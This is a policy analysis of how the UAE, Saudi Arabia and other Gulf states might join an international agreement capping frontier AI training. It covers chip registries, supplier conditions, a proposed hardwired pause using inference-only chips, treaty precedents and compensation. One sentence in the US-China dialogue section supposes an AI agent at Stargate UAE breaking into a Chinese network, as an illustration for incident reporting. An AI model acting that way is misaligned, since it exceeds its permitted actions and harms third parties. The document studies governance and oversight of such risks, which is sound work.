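TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be the natural place to start a chip registry, but China does not accept Taiwan as a state and would probably refuse to sign a treaty alongside it. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA either, yet the agency has inspected its nuclear material for decades under an arrangement that also involves the United States. An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement.

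### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Nuclear exporters have tried to make inspections a condition of sale since the 1970s. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear test in 1974, a few exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on export guidelines by consensus, and each carries them out under its own laws. The guidelines are not a treaty, so no court can enforce them.

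At first, a buyer usually had to accept IAEA safeguards only on what it imported. Iraq showed the weakness of that approach by building a secret weapons program next to its inspected facilities. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to make new sales of reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes were exempt.

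A similar rule for chips would let the UAE buy from Nvidia only if it declared every advanced AI chip in the country, including Chinese ones. This would be much stronger than inspecting only the sites that hold American hardware. It would also give suppliers leverage over dispersed and underground data centers, because hiding one would put the chip supply to all the others at risk.

The 1992 rule's effect is hard to measure. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted full safeguards at around the same time, but each had its own political reasons for doing so. India refused and kept its weapons program outside inspections. Suppliers had less influence over India than over the other three because it built most of its reactors itself and could more easily do without them.

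Members also made exceptions. Russia justified building two reactors in India by saying the deal dated from 1988. China joined the group in 2004 and later sold Pakistan more reactors than other members thought the rules allowed, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. In September 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from the full-safeguards rule. India kept its nuclear weapons but promised in return to separate its civilian and military facilities, let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones, adopt an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

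Supporters of the exemption argued that more Indian reactors would be under inspection than before, and they were right. Critics replied that it rewarded a country for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and encouraged others to ask for the same treatment, as Pakistan soon did. Both effects are likely with chips too. If Washington let the UAE keep an uninspected military data center because it was a valued partner, inspectors might still gain access to the rest of the country, but Saudi Arabia would ask for the same exemption.

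The July 2026 rule already partly resembles the Indian exception. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* reports that the UAE became the only country in Washington's favored export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, which include the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Washington made the exception for strategic and economic reasons, much as it did for India.

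### Could Gulf states buy Chinese chips instead?

Chinese chips are an alternative for small data centers but not yet for a campus on the scale of Stargate UAE. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would perform about 10^15 operations per second in an 8-bit format, which is half as fast as an H100 and a fifth as fast as a GB300. A data center can compensate by using more chips and more electricity. The Gulf has the electricity, so the supply of chips is the bigger constraint.

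In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 4 percent in 2026. Chinese production may have exceeded these forecasts, but most of it goes to Chinese customers, who are short of chips themselves. The statistician William Fithian of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in late 2026 that all of China had less AI hardware than OpenAI. He also said that China could build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needed foreign components for it.

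Huawei has made only modest efforts to sell AI chips in the Gulf. In 2025 it reportedly offered buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand older chips without closing a deal. American pressure discourages purchases. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, and Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment. According to Eastland, if the Match Act becomes law with the defense bill, ASML will need American permission to service restricted machines in China. That could slow Chinese chip production further.

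Chinese chips could undermine a treaty even if they aren't competitive. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger implies that 200 MW of Chinese chips would have about as much computing power as 95,000 H100s. A Gulf site of that size could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours and one of 10^26 in 12 days. A government that had lost its supply of American chips could use such a site to break a training cap, even if OpenAI might not want to rent it. Supplier conditions would therefore need China's participation even while its chips remain inferior.

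### Would the sellers enforce the conditions?

Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells and has often opposed limits on sales. In 2025 it led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove an export bill from that year's defense package, according to Eastland. An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement only on November 30, 2026, days before its chief executive faced Congress. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* adds that the company is appointing a chief compliance officer and a chief security officer. Nvidia can evidently track chips when political pressure is strong enough, but a treaty would have to make it continue after that pressure eased.

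The US government also benefits from sales. AGSI notes that in August 2025 Trump relaxed limits on some chip exports to China in exchange for a share of the chipmakers' revenue from them. The UAE has pledged to invest more than $1 trillion in the United States, and suspending chip supplies could endanger that investment. Officials weighing a few hundred missing chips against that money might prefer to accept the UAE's explanation. A violation would be harder to overlook if a rule stopped deliveries automatically until the parties voted to resume them.

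American conditions can also change quickly, as the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule showed. The November 2026 rule that replaced it could be vulnerable in court. The law firm WilmerHale points out that Commerce previously supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. If judges struck down the rule's remote access provisions, Washington could still license physical chips but would have less control over who rented them.

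Most of these conditions are also meant to keep advanced computing away from China, so Beijing could hardly accept them as neutral verification. China has even turned down chips offered with conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell chips such as the H200 to Chinese buyers, subject to volume limits and independent testing in the United States. Chinese customs officials blocked the shipments, though probably as much to help Huawei as to avoid the conditions.

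The parties could keep the technical tools and separate them from the export restrictions. A treaty secretariat would receive location reports from every large data center in the Gulf, whether it used Nvidia or Huawei chips, but could not use the reports to enforce American trade rules. China would join as a supplier, with the same duty as the United States to stop deliveries after a violation. Washington could still refuse to sell chips to Chinese companies under its own law but would have to stop presenting that refusal as part of the treaty.

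### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The UAE and Qatar have joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains and coordinate policy among chip suppliers and buyers. The UAE joined at the beginning of 2026, according to The National, and Qatar joined at about the same time. On November 15, 2026, the two states and eight others, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Saudi Arabia did not sign it.

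The declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full, commits the UAE and Qatar to very little that anyone could check. The signatories agree on definitions of "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure", call protecting them a shared endeavor, and resolve to set up working groups. They also reaffirm a promise from the original Pax Silica declaration to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each state free to set its own policy. The text sets no limit on training, lists no chips, grants no right of inspection, and includes no deadline or penalty.

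It could still help an agreement in practical ways. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience, and another with secure supply chain hubs. Officials could use either to agree on a common format for chip records before any treaty existed. Several signatories also make chips or chipmaking equipment, although neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed.

The declaration's list of harms to critical infrastructure includes "the unauthorized exposure of the data flowing through them", which a Gulf government could cite to keep inspectors away from network traffic. The treaty could prevent this by stating that inspections under it are authorized. China would have a broader objection, since the declaration describes the signatories as "aligned partners" protecting technology from hostile actors, and Beijing would assume that the hostile actors means China.

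### The proposal for a hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a more radical use of control over suppliers. Their *hardwired pause* would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make *inference-only chips*, which run finished models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training requires. Some of these chips would have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Older chips would be phased out as the new ones became available. Three of the researchers argue in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve.

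The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and that each only needs to verify that the other is doing so. Fithian and his coauthor Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the scale of frontier training makes verification easier. Fithian estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model. If those chips were about as fast as GB300s, the run took between 2 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 2,000 times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. A violator would have to divert a very large number of chips for a long time, which is much easier to detect than a run of a few hours.

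Stargate UAE would be one of the few sites outside the United States and China large enough to matter even on this scale. Its first phase could match Fithian's estimate in four to six months, and the full gigawatt in about a month. The plan would require its owners to do the following:

1. Register all their training-capable chips. The authors warn that a pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census.
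2. Accept checks that the chips are not training new models, or settings that make training difficult, until replacements arrive.
3. Replace the chips with inference-only ones and give up the old hardware.
4. Run only approved models, if the parties adopted the strictest version.

Fithian expects the census to be feasible because purchases of expensive equipment leave records, especially when companies deduct the cost from their taxes. Companies have less tax incentive to keep such records in the UAE, which introduced a general corporate tax only in 2023 and exempts government entities. A census there would have to rely more on customs and supplier records.

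Giving up the old chips would be the most expensive step. Gulf owners would have to scrap or surrender working hardware, and the parties would need to decide who paid for it. If owners could sell the chips instead, the pause might put large numbers of them on the market while inspectors were trying to account for every one. Destroying them under supervision would be safer, and the parties could arrange for one new chip to be delivered for each old one destroyed.

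The replacements would also tie Gulf states more closely to foreign developers. A chip with OpenAI's model built into it can't run an Emirati model such as K2 Think, which the UAE released in September 2025. The UAE would need approval for its own models and enough demand to justify making special chips for them. The paper acknowledges that existing developers could become monopolists unless regulators intervened. It also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could keep using training-capable chips for declared work.

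Training and inference are harder to separate than the plan requires. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and training adjusts it toward the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing. A violator could therefore run the attempts on many inference-only chips and make the adjustments on far fewer hidden training chips. Chips with a fixed model built in would be less useful for this because the model could not be updated between rounds, but more flexible inference-only chips would still need some monitoring.

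If the plan worked, it would greatly simplify inspections in the Gulf. Inspectors could take a sample of chips from Stargate UAE to a laboratory and confirm that they could not train models, instead of monitoring every customer's work. Most of the inspection work would move to the chip factories, including those in China, which inspectors would have to watch closely. Most of Stargate UAE is still unbuilt, so its owners could order inference-only chips for the later phases and would have to replace only the chips in the first phase.

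## Would the Gulf states join an agreement, and as one party or several?

American chip sales give the UAE and Saudi Arabia a strong reason to accept an agreement that Washington supports, but either government could still refuse, delay or ask for something in return. Neither appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a limit on AI training, so the best evidence of their views is which international statements on AI they have signed.

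### What Gulf governments have signed

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

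The foreign ministers of the UAE and Bahrain were among the statement's first 22 signatories. Nobody from Saudi Arabia or Qatar was, though other leaders can still sign.

Signing committed the UAE to very little. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not directly propose a slowdown. In the Call, "verification" could also mean checking safety tests rather than anything about chips. But the Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), repeated the wording about verification when it reported the UN secretary-general's support, so the government was evidently not embarrassed by it. Emirati negotiators would now find it harder to object to international verification on principle.

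Three months earlier, by contrast, 35 countries had signed an American-backed declaration committing them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity".

The declaration came out of Pax Silica, a coalition that included the UAE and Qatar. Both probably signed the declaration, though their membership doesn't prove it. Saudi Arabia was not a member but could have signed anyway. The coalition had 24 members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, so at least 11 signatories must have come from outside it.

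| Statement | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on AI opportunity, June 2026 | Probably signed | Unclear | Probably signed | Unclear |
| Call for Control, September 2026 (first signatories) | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 (first signatories) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |

The Paris Call followed a video meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France held with leaders from eight other countries. Six states signed it, along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The call provides for independent evaluations, shared warnings of serious incidents and ways to shut models down. Bahrain attended the meeting but the UAE did not, so the lack of an Emirati signature may be weak evidence of Emirati policy.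 That same week the UAE signed a declaration on protecting children from untested AI, according to The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026).

Governments outside the Gulf also commonly support both oversight and growth. Norway helped write the Call after joining Pax Silica, and it hoped that joining would give its companies better access to advanced technology, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). A government can consistently want light rules for most AI and verification for the most dangerous models. The two positions would conflict only if an agreement capped training, and the signatures don't show which one the UAE would choose in that case. Bahrain has signed the most safety statements of the four, but it hosts far less computing than the UAE and has less to lose.

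### The US-China dialogue

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call. Days after its launch, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. According to the government texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said it would take place in November.

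This had produced few visible results by early December. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism, and at the same summit Trump said he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of a formal November round. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20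 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel also lacks a definition of an incident. A commentary in The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), contrasts it with the 1963 hotline, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

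The announcements as quoted don't mention data centers in other countries. If an AI agent running at Stargate UAE broke into a Chinese network, the American operator would probably know first and tell the US government, which would call the Chinese government. The Emirati government might find out last. It would be easy to add a rule that the government making the call must also inform the country hosting the data center, and this would give a Gulf state its first small role in the system.

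### Three forms of participation

If the two powers went on to negotiate limits, they could cover Gulf data centers in three ways.

| | Through American companies | Gulf states as separate parties | A Gulf bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares? | The United States, for sites its companies run | Each host state, for every chip on its territory | A regional office, from national lists |
| Who inspects? | American and Chinese teams, with the host's consent | The agreement's secretariat | Regional inspectors, with checks by the secretariat |
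| Who votes? | The United States and China | Each Gulf state, if the rules give it a vote | The bloc, with one vote |
| What if a Gulf state withdraws? | American companies stop restricted work there | It gets no new chips, and inspections of its existing ones continue | The members divide the quota again |

The American route would be the quickest, because the United States and China could negotiate alone and then sign consent agreements like the one that allowed Soviet inspectors into Western Europe. The UAE would not become a party, so its only duty would be to let inspectors do their work.

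This route would leave a large gap. Under the May 2025 plan, it would not have covered G42's fifth of the chips, a yearly share as large as the whole first phase of Stargate UAE. It would also not cover Oxagon, which a Saudi company is due to run, or any Gulf site with Huawei chips. If G42 became an American company, that would shrink the gap in the UAE but not the one in Saudi Arabia.

The arrangement would also depend on the UAE's continued consent. The UAE could withdraw that consent and send the inspectors home while Oracle's engineers kept working. The United States would therefore have to promise that, in that case, its companies would stop training, or disconnect the fast links between groups of chips, until inspectors returned.

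### Gulf states as separate parties

If the UAE and Saudi Arabia joined in their own names, each would have to declare all the chips on its territory, whoever made or operated them. They could also join at different times, so the UAE could sign early without waiting for Saudi Arabia.

The Gulf states would want a say in decisions. Scher and colleagues' draft gives its executive council only two members, the United States and China. Neither can outvote the other, but together they could lower the training cap without consulting the UAE. The UAE might then have to cancel a training run that had been legal when it joined.

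Adding seats for the UAE and Saudi Arabia to the council would be difficult. If every decision needed unanimity, any one of the four governments could block an urgent change. If three votes out of four were enough, the United States and the two Gulf states could outvote China. China would be unlikely to accept this while both states depend on American chips. The council could instead keep the American and Chinese vetoes and add a few rotating members, much as the UN Security Council does.

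The IAEA's statute reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in each region that has none of the ten. A similar rule for AI, based on computing capacity, might give the Middle East one seat, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have a reason to install more chips to win it.

An AI agreement needs stricter withdrawal rules than most treaties have. A member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. That is long enough for several very large training runs at Stargate UAE, so inspectors would have to stay throughout the notice period. They would also need access afterward, because the state would still have the chips. American 123 agreements offer a model, because they must require safeguards on supplied material and equipment for as long as the buyer has them, even if the agreement ends. Chip suppliers could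 write the same condition into their sales contracts.

The Gulf states could also join a coalition that doesn't include the two superpowers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers restrict dangerous AI development among themselves, verify one another's compliance and use their combined economic weight to press others to follow. Existing cooperation is much more modest. Canada and Norway agreed in March 2026 to explore wider access to computing and joint work on frontier models with safety built in, according to a joint statement from the Norwegian government (2026). The UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing, defense, AI security and international governance.

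The UAE would bring more advanced chips to such a coalition than most other members. But it gets those chips from the United States, whose president opposes global AI rules. The UAE would probably endorse the coalition's statements, as it did the Call, but wait for Washington before accepting inspections.

### A shared Gulf quota

The obvious basis for a bloc is the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), founded in 1981. Its members are six monarchies: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. They could share a computing quota, an inspectorate or both.

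The Kyoto Protocol allowed something similar. The 15 countries then in the European Union agreed to cut their combined emissions by 8 percent and divided the cut among themselves. Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28 percent, while Portugal could increase its own by 27 percent. If the group missed its total, each country was responsible for its own share. A joint Gulf quota would need the same rule, or the UAE and Saudi Arabia could each blame the other for the excess.

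Dividing the quota would be the hardest part. The table splits a quota of 1 million H100-equivalents between the UAE and Saudi Arabia and leaves out the four smaller members.

| Basis for the split | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| First phases now under construction (200 MW and 100 MW) | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| Chips approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Announced capacity (5 GW and 6 GW) | 450,000 | 550,000 |
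| Population (about 11 million and 35 million) | 240,000 | 760,000 |

Each government could pick a formula that gave it about two thirds of the chips or more. A split by population would leave the UAE with too few chips for even the first phase of Stargate UAE. Dividing them by current construction would put Saudi Arabia at a disadvantage because it started building later.

Gulf quotas would depend on the baseline date as well as the formula. An early date would discourage stockpiling, but it would also fix the quotas before most of the planned chips had arrived. A compromise could give some credit for buildings that already had walls and a grid connection on that date, since inspectors and satellites can check both.

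### Euratom and ABACC

A shared inspectorate has two working models. The older is Euratom, the European nuclear community, whose founding treaty took effect in 1958. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check. The Commission can punish companies directly by warning them, withholding nuclear material or putting them under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory under administration for sending uranium to the United States without reporting it. Similar powers over Oracle or DataVolt would let Gulf inspectors act without first asking a government to discipline its own company.

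During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom's inspections would in effect let Western allies inspect themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973 with Euratom and its member states, the IAEA could use Euratom's accounts and take part in inspections but still reached its own conclusions. China would probably make the same objection to a Gulf inspectorate. The inspectorate could do much of the routine counting, but an international secretariat would still have to check its work.

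Brazil and Argentina set up the second model in 1991. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Two commissioners from each country oversee it. A joint agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1994, again leaves the IAEA free to reach its own conclusions.

ABACC is the closer comparison because it brought together two regional rivals. Brazil and Argentina had both developed enrichment outside full international safeguards, and each wanted to know that the other was not building a bomb. They had prepared for mutual inspection through years of nuclear cooperation and presidential visits to each other's once-secret plants.

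A regional agency can also become a way to avoid stricter duties. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has an Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept their arrangement, for the time being, as an alternative to the Protocol when its members sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. Saudi Arabia, which has refused the Protocol, might like a Gulf AI inspectorate as a way to avoid stricter inspections. The other parties could prevent this by setting the secretariat's access rights before recognizing any regional body.

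Britain's departure from Euratom shows how long a replacement can take. Britain gave notice in March 2017, and its own inspectors took over fully only at the end of 2020, under new agreements with the IAEA. A Gulf state that left a regional inspectorate could not go even days without a replacement. Each member should therefore sign a standby agreement with the international secretariat on the day the regional body begins work.

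### Could Saudi Arabia and the UAE inspect each other?

The Gulf states have a poor record of building institutions together. In December 2006 the GCC announced a joint study of nuclear energy, but by 2008 the UAE had published its own policy and was seeking reactors on its own. In 2009 the UAE left the GCC's planned currency union after the other members chose Riyadh for the central bank. The location of an AI inspectorate could easily cause the same dispute, and Kuwait City or Muscat would be a safer choice than Riyadh or Abu Dhabi.

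Saudi Arabia and the UAE also compete for foreign companies. In 2021 Saudi Arabia announced that from 2024 its government agencies would stop giving contracts to foreign companies with regional headquarters in other countries. Many of these companies had theirs in Dubai. A Saudi inspector in Abu Dhabi would see the customers and equipment that Humain is trying to match.

Relations between Saudi Arabia and the UAE became much worse in Yemen. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft struck the port of Mukalla, where Riyadh said a shipment from the UAE had brought weapons for separatists. The UAE denied sending weapons and said it would withdraw its remaining forces from the country.

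However, the GCC states jointly run a grid that links their national electricity networks and lets them help one another during shortages. The Iranian attacks of 2026 also gave them a common reason to protect data centers and share information about damage.

Brazil and Argentina showed that rivals can agree to inspect each other. But each of them feared that the other might secretly build nuclear weapons, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia mostly compete for customers and influence. Neither seems to fear a secret training run by the other. Each would mainly want to know that the other's inspections were at least as strict as its own. That could justify letting Saudi and Emirati observers attend some inspections in each other's countries, without access to tenants' data.

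The Gulf states are therefore unlikely to join as a full bloc for now. The GCC could still run a joint office that trained inspectors, tested sensors and agreed on one format for chip records. If the office failed, the national agreements would continue to work.

### What could the Gulf states demand?

The bargaining power of the UAE or Saudi Arabia would depend partly on the rule for bringing the agreement into force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests names 44 states that must ratify it, and it has never taken effect because several of them have not. If an AI agreement named the UAE in the same way, the Emirati government could keep it from taking effect for every other country by refusing to ratify it.

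Rules based on shares can create the same power by accident. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it was ratified by developed countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States rejected the protocol, it could not reach that threshold without Russia. In May 2004 the EU agreed to Russia's terms for joining the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by taking effect once the United States and China had ratified it, and restricting supplies to hosts that stayed out.

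The UAE has turned down American conditions before. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because it objected to restrictions on how it could use them. Washington had also been worried about Huawei equipment in Emirati networks. G42 later agreed to remove Huawei equipment while seeking American AI technology, which suggests that whether the UAE accepts conditions depends on how much it wants the product and whether it has alternatives. It bought French fighters the same month it suspended the F-35 talks, but it has no such alternative for AI chips.

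The UAE has also bargained hard over oil quotas. In July 2021 it blocked a deal among major oil exporters because its production baseline, set in 2018, did not reflect its new capacity. It wanted a baseline of 3.8 million barrels a day and got 3.5 million, up from about 3.2 million. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait obtained higher baselines in the same settlement. If the UAE wins a concession on chips, every other host could likewise obtain one, so negotiators should work out the combined effect before offering it.

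The Tribune's commentary argues that competition between Washington and Beijing gives third countries leverage. This is partly true in the Gulf. The UAE could ask China for a council seat in return for admitting Chinese inspectors, then ask the United States for more chips to offset the political risk. But it could not credibly threaten to move Stargate UAE to Chinese hardware unless Huawei's production grew considerably.

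### What could they offer?

The Gulf states would also bring venues and money that the two powers need. Riyadh and Abu Dhabi have both hosted talks between American and Russian officials, and Abu Dhabi could also host talks between American and Chinese AI experts. It could host the secretariat too. In 2009 Abu Dhabi won the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency, and its development fund later offered $350 million in loans for projects the agency recommended. Similar funding could pay for sensors and inspector training in poorer countries.

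Gulf membership could also persuade other states to join. A developing country might dismiss an agreement between the United States and China as a way to protect their lead. That objection would be weaker if the UAE, which has spent heavily to catch up, had accepted the same limits. Malaysia and India would look closely at the terms, since both also want large data centers.

A government that hosts and pays for the secretariat might expect gentler inspections. To reduce that risk, the parties could put the headquarters in Abu Dhabi and the laboratory that analyzes sensor data somewhere else.

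### What would a pause cost them?

Because Gulf data centers could keep running existing models during a pause, their loss would depend on how much of their capacity would otherwise have trained new ones. Suppose Stargate UAE's $30 billion gigawatt lasts five years, or about $6 billion a year. If a pause left 30 percent of it idle, the loss would be $1.8 billion a year. If inference customers rented half of the idle chips at the same price, the loss would fall to $0.9 billion.

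The Emirati owners would not bear all of that loss. If a tenant had agreed to pay for a fixed amount of computing whether or not it was used, the tenant would lose the money. Any compensation should therefore go to whoever bears the loss under the contracts. A pause could also help owners of existing chips in one way, because the models running on those chips would stay current for longer.

The less measurable losses could matter more to the governments. The UAE might have to stop training its own large models, and Saudi Arabia could lose the chance to start. Both have presented AI as a way to reduce their dependence on oil, so a pause lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary, would disrupt their long-term economic plans. Saudi Arabia has argued for years at UN climate talks that oil exporters need help with the costs of other countries' climate policies, and it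 would probably make a similar argument about chips.

The other parties could compensate them in several ways:

- The United States and China could guarantee access to the best existing models and enough chips to run them.
- Companies could commit to buying inference capacity in the Gulf for a fixed number of years.
- The parties could place the secretariat, or a cluster for safety research under joint control, in a Gulf state.
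- Washington could strengthen its security commitments, which the UAE would value highly after the Iranian attacks.

A guarantee to supply chips would have to hold during unrelated political disputes. Governments have tried to solve this problem for reactor fuel. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal supply for reasons other than a safeguards violation. The UAE and Kuwait each pledged $10 million toward it. If a Gulf state gave up large training runs, a similar reserve of inference-only chips, or of rented computing in several countries, could reassure it about its supply.

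Paying hosts to cancel future plans would give them a reason to exaggerate those plans. Humain's target of more than 6 GW is already about 60 times the 100 MW now under construction at Oxagon. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical factories earned so much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, that they had a reason to produce more of it, and the EU stopped accepting most of those credits in 2013. The parties should therefore pay only for chips and buildings that inspectors have already counted.
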